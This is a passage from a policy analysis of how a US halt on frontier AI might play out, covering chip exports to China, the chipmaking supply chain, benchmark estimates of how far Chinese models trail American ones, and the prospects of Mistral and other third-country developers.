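Each 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output provides about as much computing power as 230,000 H100s, or a quarter of Huawei's output. If a halt left 10% of Nvidia's output without American buyers, and Chinese companies bought all of it, they would gain 2.3 million H100-equivalents in a year. That is more than all the compute inside China at the end of 2025. A halt that left exports open could therefore raise China's share of the world's compute considerably, even if all American chips kept running. Fewer chips would be left for China if American companies kept buying them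 to serve their customers.

Current rules allow some of this trade. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms for selling H200-class chips to China. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. If American companies bought less, this cap would stop rising and might fall, depending on the period over which officials count shipments. The rule also forbids taking factory capacity away from American customers, a condition that would be easier to meet during a halt because those customers would order less. The newer chips that American developers mostly buy would still be barred from sale to China unless Washington changed the rules, and Nvidia would have a strong reason to ask for that change.

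McGuire estimated that sales of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. According to Grunewald, only about 40,000 had reached the mainland by November. Beijing had held back most imports, apparently to protect demand for Chinese chips. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) describes a Reuters report of about 600,000 more in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's approval. Letting them in would give China nearly as much compute as Epoch AI thinks smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. An American halt might well persuade Beijing to do so, since the chips would be more valuable to China if it had a chance of taking the lead.

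## Chip design and manufacture in the United States and allied countries

Most of the factories that make AI chips are in Taiwan and South Korea, so an American halt would leave them running. Whether they kept supplying developers not covered by the halt would depend on the US government and several others.

### One chip, stage by stage

Nvidia's B300, a recent flagship AI chip, is an American design. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, and chips designed by Google, Amazon and AMD provide most of the rest.

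TSMC then makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. It makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). Other published shares are lower because they measure different things. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of the revenue of all contract chipmakers, including those that make simple chips, with Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. Bloomberg Economics (carried by Insurance Journal, 2026) estimates Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, rather than TSMC's, at 62%. For AI chips, 90% is probably too low, since TSMC makes nearly all of them.

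TSMC also joins the dies to their memory, using a method called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that CoWoS places the logic dies and the stacks of HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC controls essentially all of the world's CoWoS capacity, which grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. IDC (2026) reports a target of 125,000 wafers a month.

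The B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than double the amount in the H200. Memory now makes up about two thirds of component costs across the main American AI chips. SK Hynix had 50% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

TSMC and the memory makers depend in turn on suppliers of machines and materials. ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, relies on a light source from California and mirrors from Germany. Chip factories get their tools for depositing, etching and inspecting layers of material largely from American companies and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and their light-sensitive chemicals mostly from Japan. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* finds that the United States and friendly countries control many of these lesser-known inputs.

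| Stage | Leading company | Its share | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | over 66% of AI compute in use | United States |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC | about 90% | Taiwan |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | nearly all | Taiwan |
| HBM | SK Hynix | 50% (83% with Samsung) | South Korea |
| EUV lithography | ASML | all | Netherlands |

### Why chipmaking is more concentrated than data centres

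Anyone with enough money, electricity and chips can build a data centre, but making chips requires know-how that companies acquire over many product generations. A new chip factory also takes two to four years to build and costs billions of dollars. Booms and busts have bankrupted one memory chip maker after another. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and now has three main ones.

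Other companies have comparable technology. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought chips made with 2-nanometre processes to market before TSMC. But Samsung's contract chipmaking business earns about 8% as much as TSMC, so it could replace only a small part of TSMC's output. Designers would also first have to adapt their chips to Samsung's process.

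Because a chip has to pass through every stage, either Taiwan or South Korea could stop most of the world's production of AI chips, but neither they nor the United States could keep it going alone. TSMC's first Arizona factory makes 4-nanometre chips and the company plans five more factories there, but nearly all advanced AI chips are still packaged in Taiwan.

The United States has broader legal reach than any other country. Its foreign direct product rule lets it regulate sales of foreign-made goods that incorporate American technology, software or equipment, according to the legal blog Law in Action. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American tools, so the rule formally covers most of what TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix make. In practice, it works best when those companies' home governments help enforce it.

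### What each government could stop, and how soon

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates a logic die roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it roughly eight weeks before. The HBM must be available when packaging begins. If supply to a stage stops, chips that have already passed that stage can still be finished, which gives the delays in this table.

| Government | What it could withhold | When deliveries of new chips would fall |
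|---|---|---|
| United States | Finished chips of American design | At once, for the buyers it refuses |
| Taiwan | Finished chips | At once |
| Taiwan | Packaging | After about 8 weeks |
| Taiwan | Logic dies | After about 16 weeks |
| South Korea | About five sixths of HBM | After about 8 weeks, or when stocks run out |
| Japan | Chemicals and other materials | About 16 weeks after factories use up their stocks |
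| Netherlands | New EUV machines | After years, since they equip future factories |

The Netherlands and Japan could act faster by withdrawing spare parts and servicing for machines they have already sold. The effect would reach chip deliveries before it reached the computing power in operation, because newly delivered chips take another one or two quarters to install. If Taiwan stopped making logic dies, the world's operating AI compute would keep growing for roughly seven to ten months.

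Buyers who expect a supply cut can delay its effects further by stockpiling. In December 2024, just before American controls ended HBM sales to China, Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks to Chinese customers. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that is enough for almost 900,000 chips, or about a year of Huawei's production at its 2025 rate. China was still drawing on stockpiles of foreign supplies in 2026. If governments negotiated an allied halt in public, Chinese companies would have time to stockpile again.

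### The chips already installed

Installed chips would keep running even if new supply stopped completely. If yearly additions keep growing about 2.5-fold, the world's stock will rise from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 53 million at the end of 2026 and 135 million a year later. If deliveries ended at the start of 2027, the world would finish that year with about 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had. But 53 million H100-equivalents is about 30 times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, so developers outside the halt could still train frontier models if they could rent enough of that compute.

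A March 2025 Epoch AI analysis found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip came out a median of 3.9 years after the chip did, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across designs. Developers usually switch to newer chips because they do more work for the same money, so they would use old chips for longer if no new ones arrived. The present shortage has already had this effect. Meta is extending the planned life of some older data centres, and CNAS reports that renting an H100 costs more than it did several years ago. Some chips would still break. If a tenth failed each year, 73% would be working after three years.

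A cut in the chip supply does the most harm to a developer that needs to increase its compute. A Chinese developer would probably need to do so to surpass the most advanced American models, unless better algorithms made up the difference.

### Sold-out factories

Electricity for data centres was the usual limit on new AI compute in 2024 and 2025, but in 2026 the limit became the supply of chips. TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and have run near or above 100% since late 2025, partly because the company has put off maintenance. Customers have booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, and booked all the capacity of a planned factory in Arizona before construction started. TSMC and the main memory makers contributed to the shortage by investing less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022.

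The component in shortest supply was packaging in late 2024 and memory in 2025, and advanced logic has been a growing problem since. The supply of high-bandwidth memory responds slowly because each gigabyte takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Epoch AI expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027, and the chief executive of SK Hynix has said the shortage could continue until 2030.

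A cut in South Korean memory production could do almost as much damage to AI as a cut in Taiwanese chip production. In 2025 the four main American designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. If TSMC had lost half of its advanced wafer production that year, AI companies could in principle have outbid phone makers for what remained. If the world had lost half of its HBM, AI companies would have had no comparable group of customers to outbid, and production of their chips would have fallen by nearly half. This difference between logic dies and memory will shrink as AI chips take up more of TSMC's 3-nanometre lines.

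The shortage also means other customers would want much of the capacity that American developers gave up in a halt. In March 2026, when H200 sales to China stalled, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity reserved for those chips to Rubin chips for American companies. Nvidia could make the opposite change during a halt if export rules allowed.

### Exposure to a supply shock

China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks, according to an October 2026 Epoch AI report by Daniel Carey. He traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modelled a disruption in Taiwan and a decoupling of the two economies. Bloomberg Economics similarly estimates that a war over Taiwan would cut China's GDP by 11% in the first year and America's by 6.6%, a ratio of 1.7. A war would also do much damage unrelated to chips, so the two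 ratios need not match.

Both estimates cover whole economies, in which chips go into cars, phones and factory equipment. For AI, the effect could be the reverse. If Taiwan produced nothing for a year, the United States would lose nearly all of its new AI chips, while Huawei could continue making its much smaller volume with Chinese suppliers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that a conflict there would threaten the future of the American AI industry. The figure of 2.7 is a reason to expect Beijing to take a threat to its general chip supply seriously, but it does not measure how much a cut would slow Chinese AI developers.

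### What allies would add to a halt

If the United States alone stopped selling chips to China, foreign companies would take over much of the business. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants fewer export controls, modelled a complete ban on sales of American chips to China. It estimated that American companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. Companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain $62 billion of that, and mainland Chinese companies $9 billion.

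The model covers all kinds of chips and assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule. For finished AI chips, the loss to allied companies would be smaller, because few companies outside the United States and China design anything comparable to Nvidia's. Allied suppliers matter more for the parts of the supply chain that would help China make its own AI chips: Korean memory, Samsung's factories, and Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools.

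American law can already restrict many of these sales, as the controls on high-bandwidth memory did. Allied governments would add inspections at factories and ports, and their own laws would still apply if a company removed the American technology from its products. In an allied halt, they could also refuse chips to developers in countries that American controls don't cover now.

Such a commitment would be expensive for them. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are the three most valuable companies in Asia that are not state-owned. TSMC's revenue was on course to grow by 44% in 2026, according to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026). If American orders fell during a halt, the governments of Taiwan and South Korea would be asking these companies to turn down Chinese customers when the companies most needed them. Chinese factories would not have this problem, and Rhodium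 Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that China's protected home market and vast production capacity give it a scale that only a coalition can match. A long allied halt might need some arrangement to keep the allied factories in business.

China could also retaliate. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, as does about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) argues that American self-sufficiency is unrealistic, but that reserves and second suppliers could greatly reduce China's leverage. Building those up before a halt would make the threat of retaliation less effective.

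### How soon China could replace foreign suppliers

Chinese companies were working on domestic chipmaking well before the current export controls, which have given them more reason to continue. Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose from $22 billion in 2022 to $36 billion in 2023, according to Federal Reserve staff. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report which finds that Chinese companies benefited from the restrictions.

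China's progress is clearest in memory. The Chinese company CXMT raised its share of the market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The market grew almost fivefold in that time, largely because prices soared. If these are shares of revenue, CXMT's sales rose roughly twelvefold, so the shortage is helping to pay for Chinese expansion. HBM is harder to make, and Counterpoint Research lists no Chinese company in that market. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's in 2028, which suggests that HBM will still be limiting Chinese production then.

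Packaging seems to be a smaller obstacle. Huawei is on course to fit HBM to about 750,000 chips in 2026 without TSMC's help, so Chinese companies can already package at that scale. They would have to package several times as many chips if memory became plentiful.

Lithography is probably where China will take longest to catch up. Without EUV machines, SMIC prints fine features by exposing the same layer several times with older deep ultraviolet equipment, which takes longer and causes more defects. Deloitte expects China to continue with these workarounds beyond 2026. Forecasts of China's progress differ partly because they refer to different milestones. In Rhodium Group's optimistic case, China expands production enough by 2030 to narrow the gap in compute considerably, even under strict controls. According to Alexander, China itself expects to need about ten years to catch up fully in chip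 production.

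## How far Chinese models trail American ones

China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in chipmaking. In 2026, estimates of how long Chinese models take to match American ones ranged from a couple of weeks to about eight months, depending largely on which models and tests people compared.

### How to calculate the lag

The usual method is to measure the time between the date an American model first passed a Chinese model's score and the Chinese model's release. The score often comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one number per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

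The six-month lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example. The reader who replied to Abu Baker gave its ECI as 162, and Epoch AI's table gives 161.71 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Treating the two scores as equal gives

lag = 23 October − 23 April = 6 months.

But K3.1 Pro's score of 162 is rounded. If the exact score is above 161.71, the first American model to pass it was probably Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June and scores 162.48. The lag would be four and a half months.

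The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.95 to 164.88, and the leading models' scores take about five months to rise by that much. Epoch AI revises its scores as results come in, and Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159* reported a first score for the model almost three points below the current one. An estimate of the lag based on one pair of models could easily be wrong by two or three months.

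Counting the lag from an American release can give a very different answer from counting it from a Chinese one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025, 34 days after OpenAI's o1 had passed that level with 142.7. But no Chinese model matched o1's score until one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models did so in July, seven months after o1's release. A new model usually passes a range of scores at once. American models had reached the top of R1's range most recently, so R1's lag was shortest there. Counting from Chinese releases therefore tends to give shorter lags than counting from American ones.

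Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 were released four months apart, which matches the minimum, so Epoch AI probably measures the gap from the American model's release date.

### The lag since 2023

This table counts from the Chinese releases, using Epoch AI's scores from August 2026 and the reported 162 for K3.1 Pro.

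| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First American model above it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B (01.AI) | November 2023 | 117.0 | GPT-4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | GPT-4 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 |
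| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 162 | GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Fable 5 | 6 or 4.5 |

Chinese models trail American ones by fewer months than in 2024, but the gap in scores has not narrowed. DeepSeek-V2 was 14 months behind but scored only three points below the best American model at the time, because the best models had hardly improved in the year after GPT-4. Kimi K3 was about four months behind and scored five points below. American models now improve so quickly that a shorter lag can mean a larger difference in capability.

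The lag also grows every day until the next Chinese release. K3 trailed by 4.4 months when it came out. If no other Chinese model overtook it, the lag had reached seven and a half months by the day before K3.1 Pro appeared. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes those months as a lull in which Chinese companies released fast, cheap models but no flagships, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released stronger models. China would therefore have appeared to be falling behind in early October and catching up three weeks later.

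The lag also depends on which American models are included. OpenAI's Pro versions use extra computing power on each answer, and leaving them out would cut K3's lag at release to under three months.

In May 2025 RAND expected China to match American models that year, but by this index the best Chinese model at the end of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2, was almost nine points below GPT-5.2 Pro. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* was more accurate, putting the leading Chinese developer about six months behind in mid-2026. Abu Baker cites the Institute for Progress's assessment as evidence that China is more than one to three months behind. Anthropic thinks the China policies it favours could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, two to four times the recent lead.

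### Government evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, calculates a lag from its own results. CAISI (2026) treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task so that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

It gives each subject area equal weight, so a model can't make up for weak results in one by taking many tests in another. In May CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. Epoch AI's scores match this, since GPT-5 was also the first American model to score higher than V4 Pro on the ECI.

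Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, came out four days before DeepSeek's V4 Pro and scored higher on that index, about five months behind American models. The eight-month lag that people often quote for China may therefore mostly reflect DeepSeek's position.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 trails by seven months overall.

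CAISI and Epoch AI don't always agree so well. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cybersecurity and mathematics. Epoch AI's scores at the time put the two models 6.5 points apart, which is equivalent to more than five months of progress at the frontier.

Kimi K3 has had a narrower government test, covering only cyber skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never achieved full control of the target program in 41 attempts at writing exploits, whereas the strongest American models did so in about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten tries, which was unexpected given that GLM-5.2 averaged only 11 steps.

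### Why rankings show a small gap and harder tests a larger one

Rankings based on users' preferences put K3 level with or ahead of American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 finished above Claude Opus 4.8 in the text ranking run by Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The news site The Decoder reports that K3 also came first in Arena's ranking for web-page code, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, voters would prefer K3's page about 57% of the time. But K3 solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, while some American models solved close to 90%.

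Voters can see whether a web page looks good, but most can't tell whether a difficult proof is right. Once two models both answer everyday questions well, votes may depend on style, and a large difference in mathematical ability hardly affects the ranking.

Easy benchmarks also hide differences because no model can score above 100%. According to CAISI's ratings, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. With that ratio, if V4 Pro solves a task 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 99.8% of the time, a difference of only three points. If V4 Pro's rate is 44%, GPT-5.5's would be 92%, a difference of 48 points. The actual results show a similar but smaller contrast. The two models scored within about three points of each other on three high-school mathematics tests. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of translating programs into other programming languages, V4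 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Difficult or private tests do not always favour American models. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3, averaging nearly an hour per task, was rated 1,543 on a fully private test of office work, second only to Fable 5 at 1,574. On 60 coding tasks that require an experienced engineer's judgement, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives K3.1 Pro 16.7% and the best American model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, 50.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 16.1%, so the gap on that test separates Anthropic and OpenAI from everyone else.

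General indexes mix easy and hard tasks, and their gaps are difficult to convert into time. Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models* reports that K2.6 scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index in April, against 57 for the leaders, when its ECI lag was five months. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was also three points behind in October, with 55 against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 came out in September, so if it was the first model above 55, the lag on this index was under two months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3%, but converting that to months requires knowing how fast scores are rising.

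Some analysts concluded from K3 that Chinese models no longer lagged American ones. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", summarised in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The mathematics and cyber results make that hard to accept as a general claim, but it is more plausible for office work and web design.

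### Benchmark tuning and unreleased models

Developers can choose favourable benchmarks or train their models on similar tasks, and test questions can end up in the training data. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about two months behind rather than eight. DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months, according to The Cipher Brief. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both less than three months old. But GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whose tasks nobody outside CAISI could train on. American companies have the same incentives, so private tests are a better measure of both countries' models.

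American companies also hold models back, which makes the American lead look smaller. RANE (2026) points out that the comparisons with K3 excluded Anthropic's Mythos, which was not publicly available. CAISI did test an early version of Mythos when it assessed GLM-5.2. On the exploit-writing benchmark, Mythos scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%, so including Mythos nearly doubled the gap. On PortBench, including Mythos made almost no difference, as it scored 80% and GPT-5.5 78%.

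If companies release their models at different speeds, release dates give the wrong lag:

lag in development = lag in release + time the American model waited − time the Chinese model waited.

For a halt, the lag in development matters more than the lag in release, because it shows what each side can already build. Suppose a Chinese model comes out six months after an equally capable American one, and the American company had held its model for three months before release while the Chinese company held its for one. The Chinese company was then eight months behind in development. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, and outsiders know even less about those than about unreleased American ones.

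Safety measures can also lower a model's score. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working exploits before publishing its weights, so a cyber test of the public version would make Moonshot look further behind than it is. CAISI avoids part of this problem for American models by switching off their external filters, but it can't undo what a developer has trained into the model.

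### What Chinese developers have shown they can train

These are the highest scores in Epoch AI's table for the main Chinese developers up to early August 2026:

| Developer | Model | ECI | Lag at release, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 8 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 7 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 10 |

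Moonshot has made the largest recent advances. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Cunningham estimates 2.4 × 10^25 for K3, a nearly sixfold increase in eight months. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3.1 Pro uses the same base model with much more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. The extra training raised the model's ECI by nearly five points in 14 weeks, slightly faster than the frontier's usual pace.

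Alibaba has trained a model almost as large, with 2.4 trillion parameters. It claimed that a preview of Qwen 3.8 Max was second only to Fable 5, NDTV reports, but several older American models score higher on the ECI. DeepSeek's strength is low cost. V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them. Three months later, a cheaper DeepSeek model scored five points higher than V4 Pro on the ECI. Z.ai, which had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, came within seven months of the frontier.

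The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, so these results may overstate what Chinese companies could do alone. Even without Moonshot, China would have been only about five months behind in early August, because Alibaba nearly matched K3's score within three weeks.

The table has no scores for ByteDance, Tencent or Xiaomi, so Chinese companies could be closer to the frontier than it suggests. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro among the leading models that K3.1 Pro overtook in October. ByteDance is a more important omission because it rents so much computing power abroad.

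## Frontier developers outside the United States and China

Outside the United States and China, the strongest developer is Mistral, a French company. For Mistral or anyone else in a third country to carry on frontier work during a US-only halt, three conditions would have to hold:

1. The developer has a recent model no more than about a year behind the frontier.
2. It has access to enough chips for a frontier-scale training run.
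3. A company that American law does not bind controls both the model and the chips.

A frontier-scale run here means 10^26 FLOP in three months, which takes about 32,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak speed. This is a modest standard. Epoch AI's speculative estimates for two American models from the summer of 2025 are 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4.

### Mistral

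Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it the best model from outside the United States and China (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). Open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored higher.

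Comparing Large 4 with one of those Chinese models gives a rough estimate of its lag. 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026) reports that the preview scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's general index, one point below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's previous Flash model, from the end of July, has an ECI of 154.4, a level that American models first passed in December 2025. If Large 4 is about as capable as that earlier Flash model, it came out ten months behind the American models. The lag is shorter if DeepSeek improved Flash much between the two versions.

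The final version of Large 4 scores 26 on a newer edition of the index, so the lower score doesn't mean the model got worse. Maier (2026) notes in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that this score ranks it tenth of the 23 models in that comparison.

Large 4 is closer to the best Chinese models in coding. Mistral reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a test of command-line work from 28% to 41%. In blind comparisons by Surge AI, graders chose Large 4's code over Kimi K3's 64% of the time, but chose Claude Opus 5.5's over Large 4's in 78% of comparisons. Mistral also reports that Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing and patching security flaws. Maier points out that several leading American models score near zero on that test because they refuse the task.

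Earlier Mistral models trailed by similar periods, counting from their release dates and using Epoch AI's scores from the end of 2025:

| Mistral model | Released | ECI | First American model above it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 120.9 | GPT-4 | 11 |
| Mistral Large 2 (updated) | November 2024 | 128.3 | GPT-4o | 6 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 134.9 | o1-preview | 8 |

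These lags are very uncertain. The 90% interval for Medium 3's score runs from 125.6 to 136.5, so even if the American scores were exact, its lag could be anything from five months to more than two years. Going by the central estimates, though, Mistral has stayed within about a year of the frontier since early 2024, so it probably meets the first condition.

It falls short on chips. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. The run took about two months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Each of these chips does roughly 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the cluster amounts to about 9,500 H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak speed for 60 days,

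training compute = 9,500 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (5.2 × 10^6) ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The true figure may be closer to 10^25 FLOP, which a model with 49 billion active parameters would need if Mistral used as much training data as Meituan did for LongCat. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large 2, first released in July 2024. Mistral's largest training runs therefore seem not to have grown in two years, while those at the frontier kept growing. Better methods must have made up for much of the difference in compute.

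A run of 10^26 FLOP would take that cluster about ten months. Mistral could afford a bigger one, since it raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of over €21 billion. The extra chips it would need to meet the second condition would cost about $400 million, not counting buildings and power, if they were priced like the servers in the Supermicro smuggling case, which were worth about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. The planned one-gigawatt campus in France, where Mistral is the listed user, would have room for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, even if each used as much power as an H100.

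Mistral is strongest on the third condition. It runs its own data centres and offers a European service that does not depend on other digital providers. Some of its investors are American, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Congress could forbid them to invest more, but Mistral would still be a French company even though they own some of its shares. The US government would have more power over Mistral's future chips, because it could stop Nvidia from delivering them.

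### Google DeepMind and other mixed cases

Google DeepMind began as a London company, and many of its researchers still work there, but Google has owned it since 2014. One Epoch AI table lists DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro as both British and American, and another lists it as American only. When it came out in November 2025, the model had the world's highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's finding that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States therefore depends on counting DeepMind as American.

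For a US-only halt, Google's London laboratory should count as American, because the order would bind Google there as well as in California. Google might try to sell the laboratory to a British owner, but the US government could block the transfer of Google's weights, code and chips. Without them, Britain would have little more than the researchers. The highest-scoring model in Epoch AI's table from a developer it lists as purely British is Stability AI's Stable Beluga 2. It came out in July 2023 and scored below GPT-3.5, an American model released 16 months earlier.

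Former employees of American companies have founded several foreign developers, including Mistral, Cohere in Canada and Sakana AI in Japan. Nvidia has invested in all three. Having founders who used to work for American companies does not bring a developer under American law, and having American shareholders matters less than using data centres run by an American company. In 2024 the Canadian government promised Cohere up to C$240 million towards computing power at a new data centre in Canada, which the American company CoreWeave was to run. A halt that covered cloud providers could close that data centre to frontier training even though the building, the customer and the public money were all Canadian.

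### Canada, Asia, Israel and the Gulf

If Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China in October, every model from these countries that Artificial Analysis had tested was weaker. They probably trail the frontier by more than ten months, and some by much more. The United Arab Emirates' Falcon-180B, for example, scored 111 on the ECI in September 2023, a level Google's PaLM had passed 17 months earlier.

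Several of these countries could have plenty of data centre capacity by the end of the decade. The sizes below come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI. The forecast warns that projects this large may not all succeed.

| Country | Developers include | Announced sites of 1 GW or more |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute, G42 | 5 GW |
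| India | Sarvam AI | 5 GW in total |
| South Korea | LG, Naver | 4 GW in total |
| Canada | Cohere | 3.6 GW in total |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain | 3.5 GW in total |
| Japan | Sakana AI, Preferred Networks | none listed |
| Israel | AI21 Labs | none listed |

One gigawatt is more than 20 times the power a frontier-scale run needs by the standard used here. These countries may therefore have enough chips for such a run before they have developers able to carry it out. But many of the sites will serve foreign customers, so domestic developers can't count on getting space in them.

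South Korea could use its high-bandwidth memory to bargain for chips, and Japan could use its chipmaking materials. India, Israel and the Gulf states have no comparable leverage over the supply chain, so their developers would depend more on American goodwill.

According to EU Alternative's *The State of European AI*, the German developer Aleph Alpha put together a €500 million investment package from German industry, then stopped competing at the frontier about a year later to sell software to businesses.

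### Counting models by country

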